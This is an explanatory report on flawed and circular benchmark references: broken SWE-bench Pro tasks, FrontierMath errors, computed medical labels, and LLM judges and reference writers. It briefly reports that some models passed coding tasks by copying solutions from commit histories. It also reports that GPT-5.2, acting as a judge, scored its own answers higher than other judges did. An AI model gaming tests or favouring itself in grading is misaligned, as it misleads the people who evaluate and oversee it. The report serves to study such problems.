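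OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that test too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, which then went through two reviews. In one, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code before a researcher made the final decision, and 200 tasks (27.4% of the public set) were found to be broken. In the other, five engineers formed a view of each task before seeing the filter's analysis, and they found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

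The two reviews were a useful check, but neither covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one person's audit of the entire set and puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. That seems compatible with OpenAI's estimate, which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most 70 points of the latest score, so the best model must have passed some broken ones. One reason is that some tests check too little and accept incomplete fixes. This was the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent review. Models may also have passed broken tasks by copying solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent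 of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the public records of past code changes.

### A mathematics benchmark

FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems and reviewed one another's work. Epoch AI then commissioned second reviews of a random sample and found errors in about one problem in 20. When Epoch AI later published *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be safe.

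Both figures were much too low. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid, and said it would finish a thorough human review before publishing new scores. The result, published on 12 June, is in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*: Epoch had corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, which is 42% of the total. Scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's announcement.

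The earlier sample was random, so a biased choice of problems is unlikely to explain the jump from 5% to 42%. The second reviewers probably missed many errors, because a typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and a reviewer who only reads through the solution can easily overlook a mistake. Epoch may also have applied a stricter standard in 2026, but the "fatal" errors alone were several times more common than estimated from the sample.

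### Why auditing only the failures is misleading

Auditors with limited time tend to start with the items that a model fails, because there are usually fewer of them and a wrong label is an obvious possible explanation. But a wrong label can also cause a model's mistake to be scored as correct, and an audit of only the failures will miss those cases.

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and 50 wrong labels. Model A gets 100 questions wrong, including 30 of the 50 with wrong labels. It matches the label on 910 questions, 880 where both are right and 30 where both are wrong, so it scores 91% although its true accuracy is 90%.

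Now auditors check the model's 90 failures without making any mistakes. They find and correct 20 labels that were wrong where the model was right. The model's score rises to 93%, which is further from its true accuracy than before, because it still gets credit for the 30 shared mistakes. In general, the corrected score after such an audit is a + c, the true accuracy plus the share of questions on which the model and the reference are both wrong, so it can never be too low. The corrected score is further from the true accuracy than the original score was whenever the model shares more than a third of the reference's mistakes, unless it shares all of them, in which case the audit changes nothing.

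Comparisons can suffer even more. Suppose model B is also 90% accurate and also shares 30 mistakes with the reference, including all 20 that the auditors found. Correcting those labels takes 20 successes away from B:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Score on the original labels | 91% | 91% |
| Score after an audit of A's failures | 93% | 89% |
| Score after an audit of every item | 90% | 90% |

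This extreme case shows how correcting real errors can create a four-point gap between equally good models. The audit of SWE-bench Verified had a similar limitation because it started from problems that a model often failed. One would expect to find tests that reject good fixes among such problems, and these were the main flaws it reported. The SWE-bench Pro audit, which did not start from failures alone, found tests that accept bad fixes.

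Medical researchers call this shortcut discrepancy analysis. They compare a new test with an imperfect reference and use a third test only on patients for whom the two disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* describes the method as typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* cites it as an example of how bias can arise when researchers establish the truth for only some patients. It also describes the word "agreement" as preferable to terms such as "sensitivity" when the reference is imperfect and nobody has calibrated the new test against the reference's known performance.

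The third test may not be neutral either. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* looked at studies of a new test for gut infections that works by PCR, a way of copying genetic material so that a laboratory can detect it. Four of the studies settled disagreements with other PCR-based tests. When the new test was positive and the standard methods were negative, these generally sided with the new test, as one would expect from tests that work the same way. (Using a language model to check the labels for other language models carries a similar risk.)

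One remedy that takes little extra work is to audit a random sample of the successes as well. In the example, the auditors could check all of model A's 90 failures and 91 of its 910 successes. If they found three shared mistakes in the sample, they would estimate 30 among all the successes and lower the corrected score from 93% to 90%. In a sample this small, they could easily find one or six instead, so the estimate needs a margin of error. The estimate also depends on the auditors recognising wrong labels, which Epoch's second reviewers often seem not to have done.

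## When is a ground truth circular?

A ground truth is circular when it depends on the thing it is supposed to test, so that the model's agreement with the labels would be high even if the claim being tested were false. This can happen when a team computes the labels from measurements the model also receives, when an earlier model influenced the people who set the labels, or when people acted on a prediction and so changed what they later recorded. It can also happen when a language model writes the reference answers or grades another model's output.

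### When agreement is weak evidence

A high score supports a claim only if the score would probably have been lower had the claim been false. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that its model can recognise a disease. With an independent reference, the model might have a 95% chance of a high score if it can recognise the disease and a 10% chance if it can't. A high score would then raise the team's estimate to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. If the reference mostly repeats assumptions built into the model, the two chances might be 95% and 93%, and a high score would raise the estimate only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.93), or about 51%.

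How circular a ground truth is depends on the claim being tested. If a program computes the labels from blood tests, they are a fair test of whether a model can learn the program's formula but a poor test of whether it can recognise the illness, because the model would score well even if the formula had little to do with the illness.

Circularity differs from contamination, in which a model has seen the test items during training. In one case, GPT-5.2 used a parameter name that it had apparently picked up from release notes. GPT-5.2 had played no part in writing the hidden tests, and new bug reports would have solved the problem. New items don't solve circularity, because whoever labels them will follow the same procedure.

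Circularity also differs from leakage, in which an irrelevant clue reveals the label. In *Validity, Reliability, and Significance*, Riezler and Hagmann (2021) describe a 2008 contest on detecting breast cancer in which patients' ID numbers helped to predict who had a malignant tumour, probably because the organisers had combined records from several institutions, some of which supplied the cancer cases and others the healthy patients. The labels could all have been correct, but a model that relied on ID numbers would fail at a new hospital.

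Some dependence on models does little harm. Northcutt and colleagues used models to choose which ImageNet labels people should check, and TESLA's organisers took their candidates from lists produced by the algorithms they were comparing. Such choices can skew which items a test covers. But the answers came from crowd workers and laboratory tests, and could contradict the models.

### Two ways to weigh a child

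Philosophers of science knew a version of this problem before machine learning researchers did. Riezler, in *On the Problem of Theoretical Terms in Empirical Computational Linguistics* (2014), takes it from Joseph Sneed, who argued in 1971 that scientists can sometimes measure a quantity only by assuming the theory they want to test. The usual illustration is the theory that a seesaw balances when weight times distance from the pivot is the same on both sides. You could test it on two balanced children by measuring their distances with a tape and weighing them on a spring scale. But if you only have a beam balance, which is itself a small seesaw, you have to assume the theory in order to weigh them.

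Riezler concludes that an empirical science needs a way to determine its labels without relying on the theory under test. For machine learning, this means that the annotation and the features (the properties of an item that a model uses) must not be based on the same theory of measurement.

This rule is useful but may be slightly too strict, because the type of balance matters. Suppose, contrary to fact, that balance depended on weight times the *square* of the distance. A child weighing 4 units who sits 1 metre from the pivot would then balance a child weighing 1 unit at 2 metres, because 4 × 1² = 1 × 2². Weighing the children against standard weights on a balance with equal arms would give 4 and 1. The theory that balance depends on weight times distance would then fail, as it should, because 4 × 1 is not equal to 1 × 2.

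You could now weigh the children on a steelyard, which has a hook 1 metre from the pivot on one side and a 1-unit weight that slides along the other. The maker marked the arm by assuming the theory is true. The slider balances the heavier child at 2 metres, so you read a weight of 2, and for the lighter child you read 1. The theory passes the test because 2 × 1 = 1 × 2, even though it is false.

Both instruments are beam balances, but only the steelyard relies on the part of the theory that is in doubt. Riezler himself mentions Volker Gadenne's argument that scientists can tentatively assume a theory and still test it. The equal-arm balance fits that argument. A shared theory is therefore a reason to check whether the labels would have been different if the theory were wrong.

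Riezler worries most about experts. A linguist might write a grammar, mark the correct structure of thousands of sentences with its help, and then design the features for a program that learns to choose between structures. If the program scores well, the linguist has applied the same tacit knowledge consistently in all three roles, but the score doesn't show much more than that. Asking a close colleague to do the annotation may not help, because colleagues often share the same tacit knowledge. (Neural networks now learn most of their features from raw data, so this particular overlap is probably rarer than it was in 2014.)

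He suggests three remedies. One is to hire annotators from outside the field, which forces the researchers to write instructions without technical terms. Another is to judge a system by its effect on some other task. Miyao and colleagues (2008) compared programs that analyse sentence structure by how much they improved a search of biomedical texts, and the ranking differed from the one on the standard test. The third is to use data that people produced for their own purposes, such as translations.

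Outside annotators are the least reliable of the three safeguards, because their instructions can contain a theory. Aroyo and Welty describe annotators who had to assume that geographic relations never change, and who needed no expertise to reproduce that assumption in their labels. Text from the web is also a weaker safeguard than it used to be, because language models now write some of it.

### Labels computed from the model's inputs

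A ground truth is most plainly circular when a rule produces the labels and the model receives everything the rule uses. Patent search is one example. Researchers who build programs to find earlier patents relevant to a new application usually compute relevance from citations rather than pay people to judge it. In the dataset that Riezler and Hagmann use, a patent scores 3 if it covers the same invention in another country, 2 if a patent examiner cited it, 1 if the inventor cited it, and 0 otherwise.

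Citations are a reasonable proxy for the right search results, but the test becomes circular if the search program can see them. In a 2010 competition, one team extracted the applicants' citations from each application and added them to its search results. Critics objected that the applicants' citations overlapped with the examiners' citations, which helped to define the right answers.

Medicine has a more serious example. Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, causes about 20% of all deaths worldwide and is hard to diagnose early. Under the definition introduced in 2016, called Sepsis-3, a patient has sepsis if doctors suspect an infection and the patient's SOFA score rises by at least 2 points because of it. SOFA stands for Sequential Organ Failure Assessment. It covers six organ systems, and the score for the liver depends only on the level of bilirubin, a waste product, in the blood:

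| Bilirubin (mg/dL) | Liver score |
|---|---|
| Up to 1.2 | 0 |
| Above 1.2, up to 1.9 | 1 |
| Above 1.9, up to 5.9 | 2 |
| Above 5.9, up to 11.9 | 3 |
| Above 11.9 | 4 |

Suppose doctors suspect an infection in a patient whose bilirubin rises from 1.0 to 2.5 within a day, while the other organ scores stay the same. The liver score rises from 0 to 2, so the reference label becomes "sepsis". A model that receives both bilirubin readings and the suspected infection as inputs can predict this label by learning the score's thresholds, and it would do so equally well if bilirubin had nothing to do with sepsis.

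Riezler and Hagmann found this design in several published studies and in the data for a 2019 public contest on predicting sepsis early. They point out that holding back a test set can't reveal the problem, because the same rule labels the training set and the test set.

### A test for circular features

Riezler and Hagmann propose a statistical test that looks for such a rule in the data. They tried it on records from 620 intensive-care patients in Mannheim, Germany, using the organ scores themselves as labels. It works as follows:

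1. Fit a generalized additive model, which predicts the label by adding up one curve per measurement: predicted score = constant + f₁(bilirubin) + f₂(cardiac output) + … Each curve can bend freely, and a researcher can plot it to see what the measurement contributes.
2. Calculate the share of deviance explained, written D². For numerical labels with ordinary random errors, this is 1 minus the model's squared errors divided by the squared errors from always predicting the average. A useless model has a D² of 0 and a perfect one has a D² of 1.
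3. Repeat this for every combination of suspect measurements and keep the combination with the highest D². If several tie, keep the simplest model.
4. If that D² is close to 1, add the other measurements back in. If their curves go flat at zero, they contribute nothing, and the measurements from step 3 are circular.

The researchers call the last step nullification. If bilirubin alone determines the label, the other measurements add nothing to a model that includes bilirubin. They often look useful at first because very ill patients tend to have many abnormal results at once.

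| Label | Suspect features | D² without them | D² with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver score | Bilirubin | 26% | 100% |
| Kidney score | Creatinine and urine output | 25% | 95% |
| Patent relevance | Citations and shared patent family | 62% | 100% |

In all three cases, the other features went flat or nearly flat. Riezler and Hagmann attribute the missing 5% for the kidney to a lack of patients with high creatinine and normal urine output. The form of the model may also contribute, because the kidney score is the worse of two scores and a sum of separate curves can't reproduce that exactly. For example, a patient whose creatinine and urine output each indicate a 3 gets a 3, not a 6.

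The same method works on a trained model whose training data are secret. The researchers fit an additive model to the trained model's outputs instead of the labels. For a neural network that predicted liver scores with 98.1% accuracy, the additive model explained 99% of the deviance with bilirubin as an input and 70% without it. They infer that the network had learned to apply the thresholds.

In their patent experiment, a neural network that received the citation features had an F1 score of 100%. When the researchers set those features to zero in the test data, its score fell to 0%, because it had learned to ignore everything else. A network trained without the citation features reached 75.9%, which is a much better guide to how well it would search before anyone has added the citations.

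The test detects that some inputs determine the label, but this can happen without circularity. If someone looks at puddles of pure water and records whether each has frozen, temperature will explain nearly all the labels and other measurements will add nothing, even though the observer never used a thermometer. To tell whether labels are circular, a researcher has to find out how they were made. Riezler and Hagmann therefore ask anyone who publishes a dataset with computed labels to disclose the rule that produced them. The test is also limited to the measurements that someone thought to include.

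### Predicting a label before its measurements exist

A model trained on SOFA labels can still give doctors new information if it predicts the labels ahead of time. Suppose it uses a patient's measurements at noon to predict the label at 6 p.m. The label can't be calculated yet, because nobody has taken the evening blood sample. The prediction can be wrong, because it depends on whether patients' noon measurements contain early signs of what will happen by evening. Riezler and Hagmann's examples don't cover this, since they predict scores from the measurements that define them.

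A forecast can still look better than it is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the sepsis label at 6 p.m., and 80 of those already had it at noon. A rule that repeats the noon label finds 80 of the 100 without predicting anything. A fairer test would leave out everyone who already had the label at noon, then count how many of the 20 new cases the model finds and how many false alarms it raises.

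Even a good forecast of this kind predicts the label, which may differ from what doctors mean by sepsis. In a study by Schamoni and colleagues (2019), doctors recorded each day whether they thought a patient had sepsis. Their judgements agreed only weakly with the computed Sepsis-3 labels (kappa = 0.34). Predicting the computed labels is therefore not the same as predicting doctors' judgements, though the weak agreement doesn't show which is more accurate.

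Using doctors' labels also allowed Schamoni and colleagues to find a higher risk of sepsis in patients with more platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. This contradicts the SOFA score, which treats a *low* platelet count as a sign of organ failure, but it agrees with some other research. Computed labels would have pushed the model towards the rule in the SOFA score, regardless of how platelets actually relate to sepsis.

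Riezler and Hagmann recommend discarding circular features. This makes sense when the label and the measurements come from the same moment. It seems wasteful for an early warning system, because a doctor would want the system to use the latest bilirubin reading. If the inputs are measured before the label, or doctors provide the labels, the model can use that reading and its predictions can still be wrong.

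### Labels that earlier predictors influenced

Sometimes the person who sets a label has already seen a model's prediction. A well-known example from genetics is the classification of missense variants, which are changes in a gene that swap one building block of a protein for another. Some cause disease and many are harmless, and geneticists use several programs to predict which are which. The 2015 guidelines of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics allow laboratories to count these predictions as supporting evidence when they classify a variant. A program can therefore help set the label that someone later uses to score it.

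Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose a database has 1,000 variants, and laboratory or family evidence settles the label correctly for 800 of them. The evidence for the other 200 is thin, so the curators follow an older program that is right 80% of the time. A newer program is also right 80% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the older one's.

| | Older program | Newer program |
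|---|---|---|
| Matches on the 800 independent labels | 640 | 640 |
| Matches on the 200 influenced labels | 200 | 136 |
| Score | 84.0% | 77.6% |

The newer program matches 68% of the influenced labels (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The older program scores more than six points higher overall, although the two are equally accurate. If curators had recorded the evidence behind each label, anyone could drop the 200 influenced labels and see that the programs tie.

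Grimm and colleagues (2015) studied related problems in *The Evaluation of Tools Used to Predict the Impact of Missense Variants Is Hindered by Two Types of Circularity*, which compared ten tools on five datasets. They use the term "type 1 circularity" for cases where the same variants appear in the data used to train a tool and the data used to evaluate it. This is contamination as defined above, and removing the shared variants fixes it.

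Type 2 circularity arises when *different* variants of the same protein appear in both the training and test sets. Often, nearly all of a protein's known variants have the same label. A tool trained on 20 variants of one protein, all harmful, can label a 21st harmful based only on which protein it belongs to. It will usually be right on the test, but it is of little use to a patient who has a harmless variant of that protein. The remedy is to keep all of a protein's variants in the same set.

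Grimm and colleagues use "circularity" more broadly than this report does, because neither of their two types requires a tool to have influenced any label. They showed that a comparison that ignores these types can wrongly rank the affected tools as the most accurate. Circularity in this report's narrower sense can also distort a ranking.

### Predictions that change the record

A prediction can also change what people record. Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 100 drug offences a month. The police record 30% of the offences in a district they patrol heavily and 10% in one they don't. A model predicts more offences in North, so the police patrol North heavily and record 30 offences there and 10 in South. The prediction looks correct, but predicting more offences in South would have looked correct too, because the police would then have patrolled South heavily and recorded 30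 offences there and 10 in North.

The figures then go into the training data, and the next version of the model is even more likely to pick North. Collecting more data in the same way makes this worse. The problem is smaller for burglaries, because victims usually report those whether or not a patrol is nearby.

Feedback can also make a correct prediction look wrong. If patrols deter offenders, North may have little crime in the month after a correct warning. Similarly, intensive care reduced the number of recorded deaths among the pneumonia patients with asthma.

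Checking whether a prediction was right requires knowing what would have happened if no one had acted on it. The police could choose some patrol routes at random, regardless of the model's output, and compare only districts with equally heavy patrols. They could also use surveys of residents about crime, though these work badly for drug offences, which have no obvious victim to ask.

### Language models as judges

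Many tests of language models require advice, an explanation or an essay, which a computer can't score by matching it to a stored answer. So developers often use an LLM judge, a large language model that grades the output of language models. This raises the suspicion that a judge favours its own output.

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models answer the same questions and grade all the answers, including their own. One of their tests was MT-Bench, which has 80 two-part questions on general topics and a scale from 1 to 10. These were the mean scores with one answer per question:

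| Answers by | Qwen as judge | Llama as judge | GPT as judge | Gemini as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 |

Qwen, the smallest model, tied for first place when it graded itself and came last with every other judge. Zhu and colleagues call this consistent with self-preference. The result could also mean that Qwen can't judge answers well, since it scored all five models between 7.87 and 8.02 and seems hardly to have distinguished good answers from bad ones.

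GPT-5.2 is a clearer case. The other four judges all scored Gemini's answers above GPT's, by 0.11 to 0.19 points, but GPT scored its own answers above Gemini's by 0.47. The two results differ by about 0.6 points, more than the gap that often separates competing models on public rankings. The table doesn't show why GPT scored its own answers higher. It might recognise its own style, or it might favour the same qualities when it writes and when it grades.

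Not every judge favoured itself so clearly. Claude put Gemini first, and Llama put Claude first and itself fourth. Gemini gave itself a lead of 0.17 over GPT, about the same as the neutral judges gave it. In a second test, MindEval, models play a therapist and judges grade them on set criteria such as empathy and safety. Four of the five judges produced the same ranking on this test. The fifth, Qwen, produced a different one but still put itself last. Zhu and colleagues think that specific criteria may reduce the effect of a judge's style preferences.

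Adding more questions doesn't reduce the effect of the choice of judge. If a team picks K judges at random from a panel of five, Zhu and colleagues give the variance that this choice adds to a model's score as:

judge variance = (σ²/K) × (5 − K)/4

Here σ² measures how much the five judges differ in the average score they give that model. The formula doesn't include the number of questions. For GPT-5.2 on MT-Bench, σ² was 0.339. With one judge, the variance equals σ², so the standard deviation is about 0.58 points. It falls to about 0.36 with two judges and to zero with all five. All other random variation, with one judge and 80 questions, had a standard deviation of only about 0.13.

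They propose rotating the judges, so that each one grades an equal share of the answers. This takes no more gradings than using one judge throughout. With five gradings per question, the choice of best model differed from the full panel's in 51% of repeated trials when a single randomly chosen judge did all the grading, and in 20% when the judges rotated.

A panel's verdict can still be circular. Gemini leads GPT by only 0.03 points on the average of all five judges, but by 0.16 if you leave out the two models' own gradings. When comparing two models, it seems better to exclude both as judges. Even then, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, any bias that all the judges share remains in the average. For example, if every judge gives higher scores to long answers, the average will favor them too.

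Romanchuk and Bondar argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) that having one language model check another doesn't make a conclusion any better justified, however good the second model is, because the check adds no new observation of the world. They treat readings from sensors and databases differently because these do provide such observations.

A second model can't tell you whether a particular bridge has a crack if neither model has any data about the bridge. But this doesn't rule out LLM judges in general, since a judge that reworks a calculation may find a mistake in it. Ana, Ben and Cleo, the three annotators, also saw only the comments, and their agreement was informative as long as they made their mistakes independently. An LLM judge's usefulness depends mostly on whether it makes the same mistakes as the model it grades, and better or more varied judges can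 reduce that overlap.

### Language models as authors of the reference

Some benchmarks have a language model write the reference answers. Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, used GPT-5 Mini to write 57,750 engineering questions with answers. They tested seven models on about a tenth of the questions. Three LLM judges scored each response from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the reference answer. GPT-5 came first with a mean of 4.48, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 with 4.31 and DeepSeek V3.1 with 4.30. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, came last with 2.96.

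OpenAI made the model that wrote the answers and the model that ranked first. It also made GPT-4.1 Mini, one of the three judges, and GPT-5.1, which rated a random 10% of the questions and answers for quality. Naser and colleagues anticipate the charge of circularity and offer four arguments against it.

They argue that the benchmark only compares models with one another, and that errors in the reference answers affect all models equally. This is true only if all models are equally likely to repeat those errors. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and 50 wrong reference answers, and two models each get 100 questions wrong. One comes from the same family as the author of the references and repeats 30 of its 50 mistakes, while the other repeats five. If judges give 5 points to a response that matches the reference and 2 to one that doesn't, the results are:

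| | Same family | Different family |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Responses that match the reference | 910 | 860 |
| Mean score | 4.73 | 4.58 |

The gap of 0.15 points comes from invented numbers, but it is almost as large as GPT-5's actual lead of 0.17. We can't rule out from the published scores that this lead came from shared mistakes, though GPT-5 may well have been the best of the seven at engineering.

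Naser and colleagues also argue that the model that wrote the references, the tested models and the judges "share no training pipeline". This is fair for GPT-5 Mini and Claude, but hard to accept for GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5, which one company released under one name. The three judges came from different companies and differed in strictness, but they all ranked the models in the same order, so GPT-4.1 Mini probably didn't decide the result. However, all three saw the same reference answers and would have passed on any errors in them.

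Their next argument is that if a reference answer had been wrong, at least one of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 would have given a different answer and lost points, yet all three scored at least 4.0 on 68.8% of the questions. This is decent evidence against random slips, because Claude and DeepSeek had no reason to make the same slip as GPT-5 Mini. It is weaker evidence against popular misconceptions, which all the models could have learned from the same textbooks and websites. Three annotators who all miss sarcasm can agree on the wrong label in the same way. The argument also doesn't cover the other 31.2% of questions.

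Finally, they looked for questions on which the strongest models scored 3.0 or less, since a good model should lose points when it contradicts a wrong reference. Only 1.7% of the questions met this condition, and Naser and colleagues treat that figure as an upper limit on the rate of invented facts in the references. It can't be an upper limit, because it leaves out wrong references that the strongest models agreed with, and those where lenient judges didn't mark down a correct response. Auditing only a model's failures misses the same kinds of error.

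The benchmark is still good evidence of the larger differences between models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 2 or less on 17.8% of the questions and GPT-5 on 0.1%, and only an implausible number of shared errors could produce that gap. The order of the top three is much less certain. Naser and colleagues plan to have experts check a sample of the answers against engineering codes and standards, which would provide the independent evidence that the four arguments lack.

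### Does human review solve the problem?

The obvious remedy is to have people check what the language model wrote, but how well this works depends on when they see it. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, warns of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Reviewers who read a model's proposal before forming their own opinion tend to accept it even when it is wrong, especially if they are short of time. When they do, the label is attributed to a person but is still the model's.

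Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 reference answers are wrong. An engineer who solves each problem before looking at the proposed answer might catch 40 of the errors, while one who reads the answer first might catch 15. The second engineer would leave 35 errors instead of 10, and those 35 are likely to be the most plausible ones, which a related model is most likely to repeat. A review can therefore remove errors from a reference and still leave models from the same family with much of their advantage.

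Accepting a model's answer doesn't prove that a reviewer was anchored by it, because the model may have been right. The engineers who audited SWE-bench Pro guarded against anchoring by forming a view of each task before they saw the automated analysis. A team that wants to measure anchoring directly could add some deliberately wrong answers to the ones under review and count how many its reviewers reject.

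Having people do everything unaided is slow and creates its own errors. Dietz points out that giving a single grade to a long answer is hard work, and that annotators get tired, miss details and change their standards as they go. She proposes that experts decide which pieces of information a good answer must contain, should contain or should avoid, and that a language model then look for those pieces in every answer.

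In her prototype, an expert reads unlabeled answers from several systems in random order and highlights what matters. In one example about the avocado trade in Mexico, the expert highlights a sentence about criminal groups and adds a short note. A language model then turns the note into a question, which the expert can edit. The expert can also see which answers the model would count as covering the point, and reword the question if the matches look wrong.

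This removes the most direct form of circularity, because no criterion exists until a person has proposed it, but some dependence remains. An expert who finds criteria by reading the systems' answers may never think of a point that all the systems missed, so Dietz's method would probably benefit if the expert wrote a few criteria before reading anything. The model that looks for matches may also be better at spotting a point when another model has phrased it in a familiar way. Dietz reports no user study, so we don't yet know how much the method improves on ordinary review. The matching step is at least easy to check, since a person can read a passage and see whether it mentions criminal groups.

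## Can a reference be checked without a better one?

A reference can be checked to some extent without a better one. People can check whether it gives the same answer twice, whether it agrees with references made by different methods, and whether it predicts what happens later. These checks can expose errors even when nobody knows the right answers, but they can't prove a reference right, because methods that agree may share a mistake.

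### The regress

Suppose a team doubts a radiologist's reading of a scan, so it sends a tissue sample to a pathologist. The pathologist may misread the sample, so the team asks a second pathologist, who may also be wrong. If every check requires a better reference, the team must keep checking forever, stop at a reference nobody has checked, or return to one it has already used. Most teams stop early because checks cost money. Epoch AI paid for second reviews of its mathematics problems, but those reviewers seem to have missed most of the errors.

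Scientists met the same regress when they tried to measure temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the 2004 book of that name by the philosopher Hasok Chang, gives the difficulty in four steps:

1. We want to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. We can't observe X directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury.
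3. The inference needs a law that gives X for each value of Y, X = f(Y).
4. To test that law we would have to know both X and Y, but we needed the law in order to find X.

The choice of law mattered, because thermometers with different liquids gave different readings in the same conditions:

| Mercury (°C) | Alcohol (°C) | Water (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
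| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The thermometers agree at 0 and 100 only because their makers set those two marks in freezing and boiling water. At most one of the liquids can expand evenly with temperature, and the table doesn't show which. According to the NYU notes, even the two marks needed a check, since somebody had to make sure that water always boils at the same temperature.

In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to determine which liquid thermometers should use by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. He reasoned that the mixture's temperature must be exactly halfway between the two, which was 40 on his scale of 0 to 80. A mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2, so he concluded that mercury was the right liquid.

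De Luc's reasoning assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. Suppose instead that it needs 10% more heat per degree above 50°C than below. A mixture of equal amounts at 0°C and 100°C would then settle at about 52.3°C, and De Luc would have rejected a perfect thermometer for reading 52.3°C. John Dalton objected in 1808 that mixing water was of little use until someone had settled how much heat water needs per degree, but settling that requires a thermometer you can trust.

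### Regnault's thermometers

Henri Victor Regnault, who published his results in 1847, asked whether thermometers of the same type agree with one another, which he could check without knowing any true temperature. If two of them give different readings in the same conditions, at least one must be wrong.

Mercury thermometers failed this test because their readings depended on the glass. When an air thermometer read 350°C, mercury in one kind of crystal glass read 360.5°C and mercury in ordinary glass read 354°C. Regnault then compared two air thermometers filled with air at different densities. Up to about 340°C, their readings never differed by more than 0.3°C. He decided to use only air thermometers for temperatures above 100°C.

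This test required no theory of heat, but it did require what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property can have only one value in a given situation. Chang thinks neither logic nor experience can justify this principle, but it is hard to see what measuring a temperature would mean without it.

Air thermometers could all agree and all be wrong, and Regnault never established that air expands evenly with temperature. A thermometer filled with a different gas read 317.7°C when the air thermometer read 320.7°C. If two types of thermometer had each passed his test but disagreed with each other, he could not have used the test to choose between them.

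Regnault also used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometer, to correct for the temperature of the air in its thin connecting tubes. He had just discredited mercury thermometers, but the tubes held so little air that an error in this correction had little effect. If they held 1% of the air, for instance, a 2% error in their share would change the total by only 0.02%. He also judged the finished instruments by whether they agreed with each other, which could have exposed a serious fault in the correction.

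Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. People use an existing standard to build a better one, then use the better one to correct the first. *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (Isaac, 2019) describes how this began for temperature. People first believed that a rising liquid indicated warmth because it roughly matched what they felt. Later they trusted the liquid over their own skin. Caves, for example, feel warmer in winter but are warmer in summer. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, scientists had no final proof at any stage and had to judge when the agreement was good enough to build on.

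### When agreement counts as evidence

A circle is vicious if the check would succeed whatever the facts were. The steelyard in the seesaw example involved a vicious circle because its maker had marked the arm by assuming the theory under test. Riezler and Hagmann's statistical test is meant to detect another such circle, in which a rule computes the labels from the model's inputs. Regnault's comparisons used thermometers to check thermometers, but they were a case of mutual correction because a thermometer could fail the check, and mercury thermometers did.

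Being able to fail isn't enough, though. Suppose two thermometers measure the same true temperature T. Each reading contains an error s that both instruments share, such as a wrong assumption about how air expands, and an error of its own:

reading 1 = T + s + e₁

reading 2 = T + s + e₂

reading 1 − reading 2 = e₁ − e₂

The last line doesn't contain the shared error, s, so comparing the two thermometers can't reveal it, however large it is. Neither can comparing a thousand thermometers of the same type. Detecting the error requires a method that doesn't share it. Dawid and Skene's method for estimating annotators' accuracy also can't detect errors that the annotators share.

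Isaac's best example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole of a substance. Jean Perrin estimated it from Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid. Robert Millikan used drops of oil to measure the charge of one electron. Dividing the charge of a mole of electrons (96,485 coulombs in modern values) by the charge of one (1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs) gives the constant, about 6.02 × 10²³. Brownian motion was Perrin's evidence but only a nuisance in Millikan's experiment, so an error in the theory of Brownian motion would have affected their results differently. Other scientists got similar values from the glow of hot objects and the blue of the sky.

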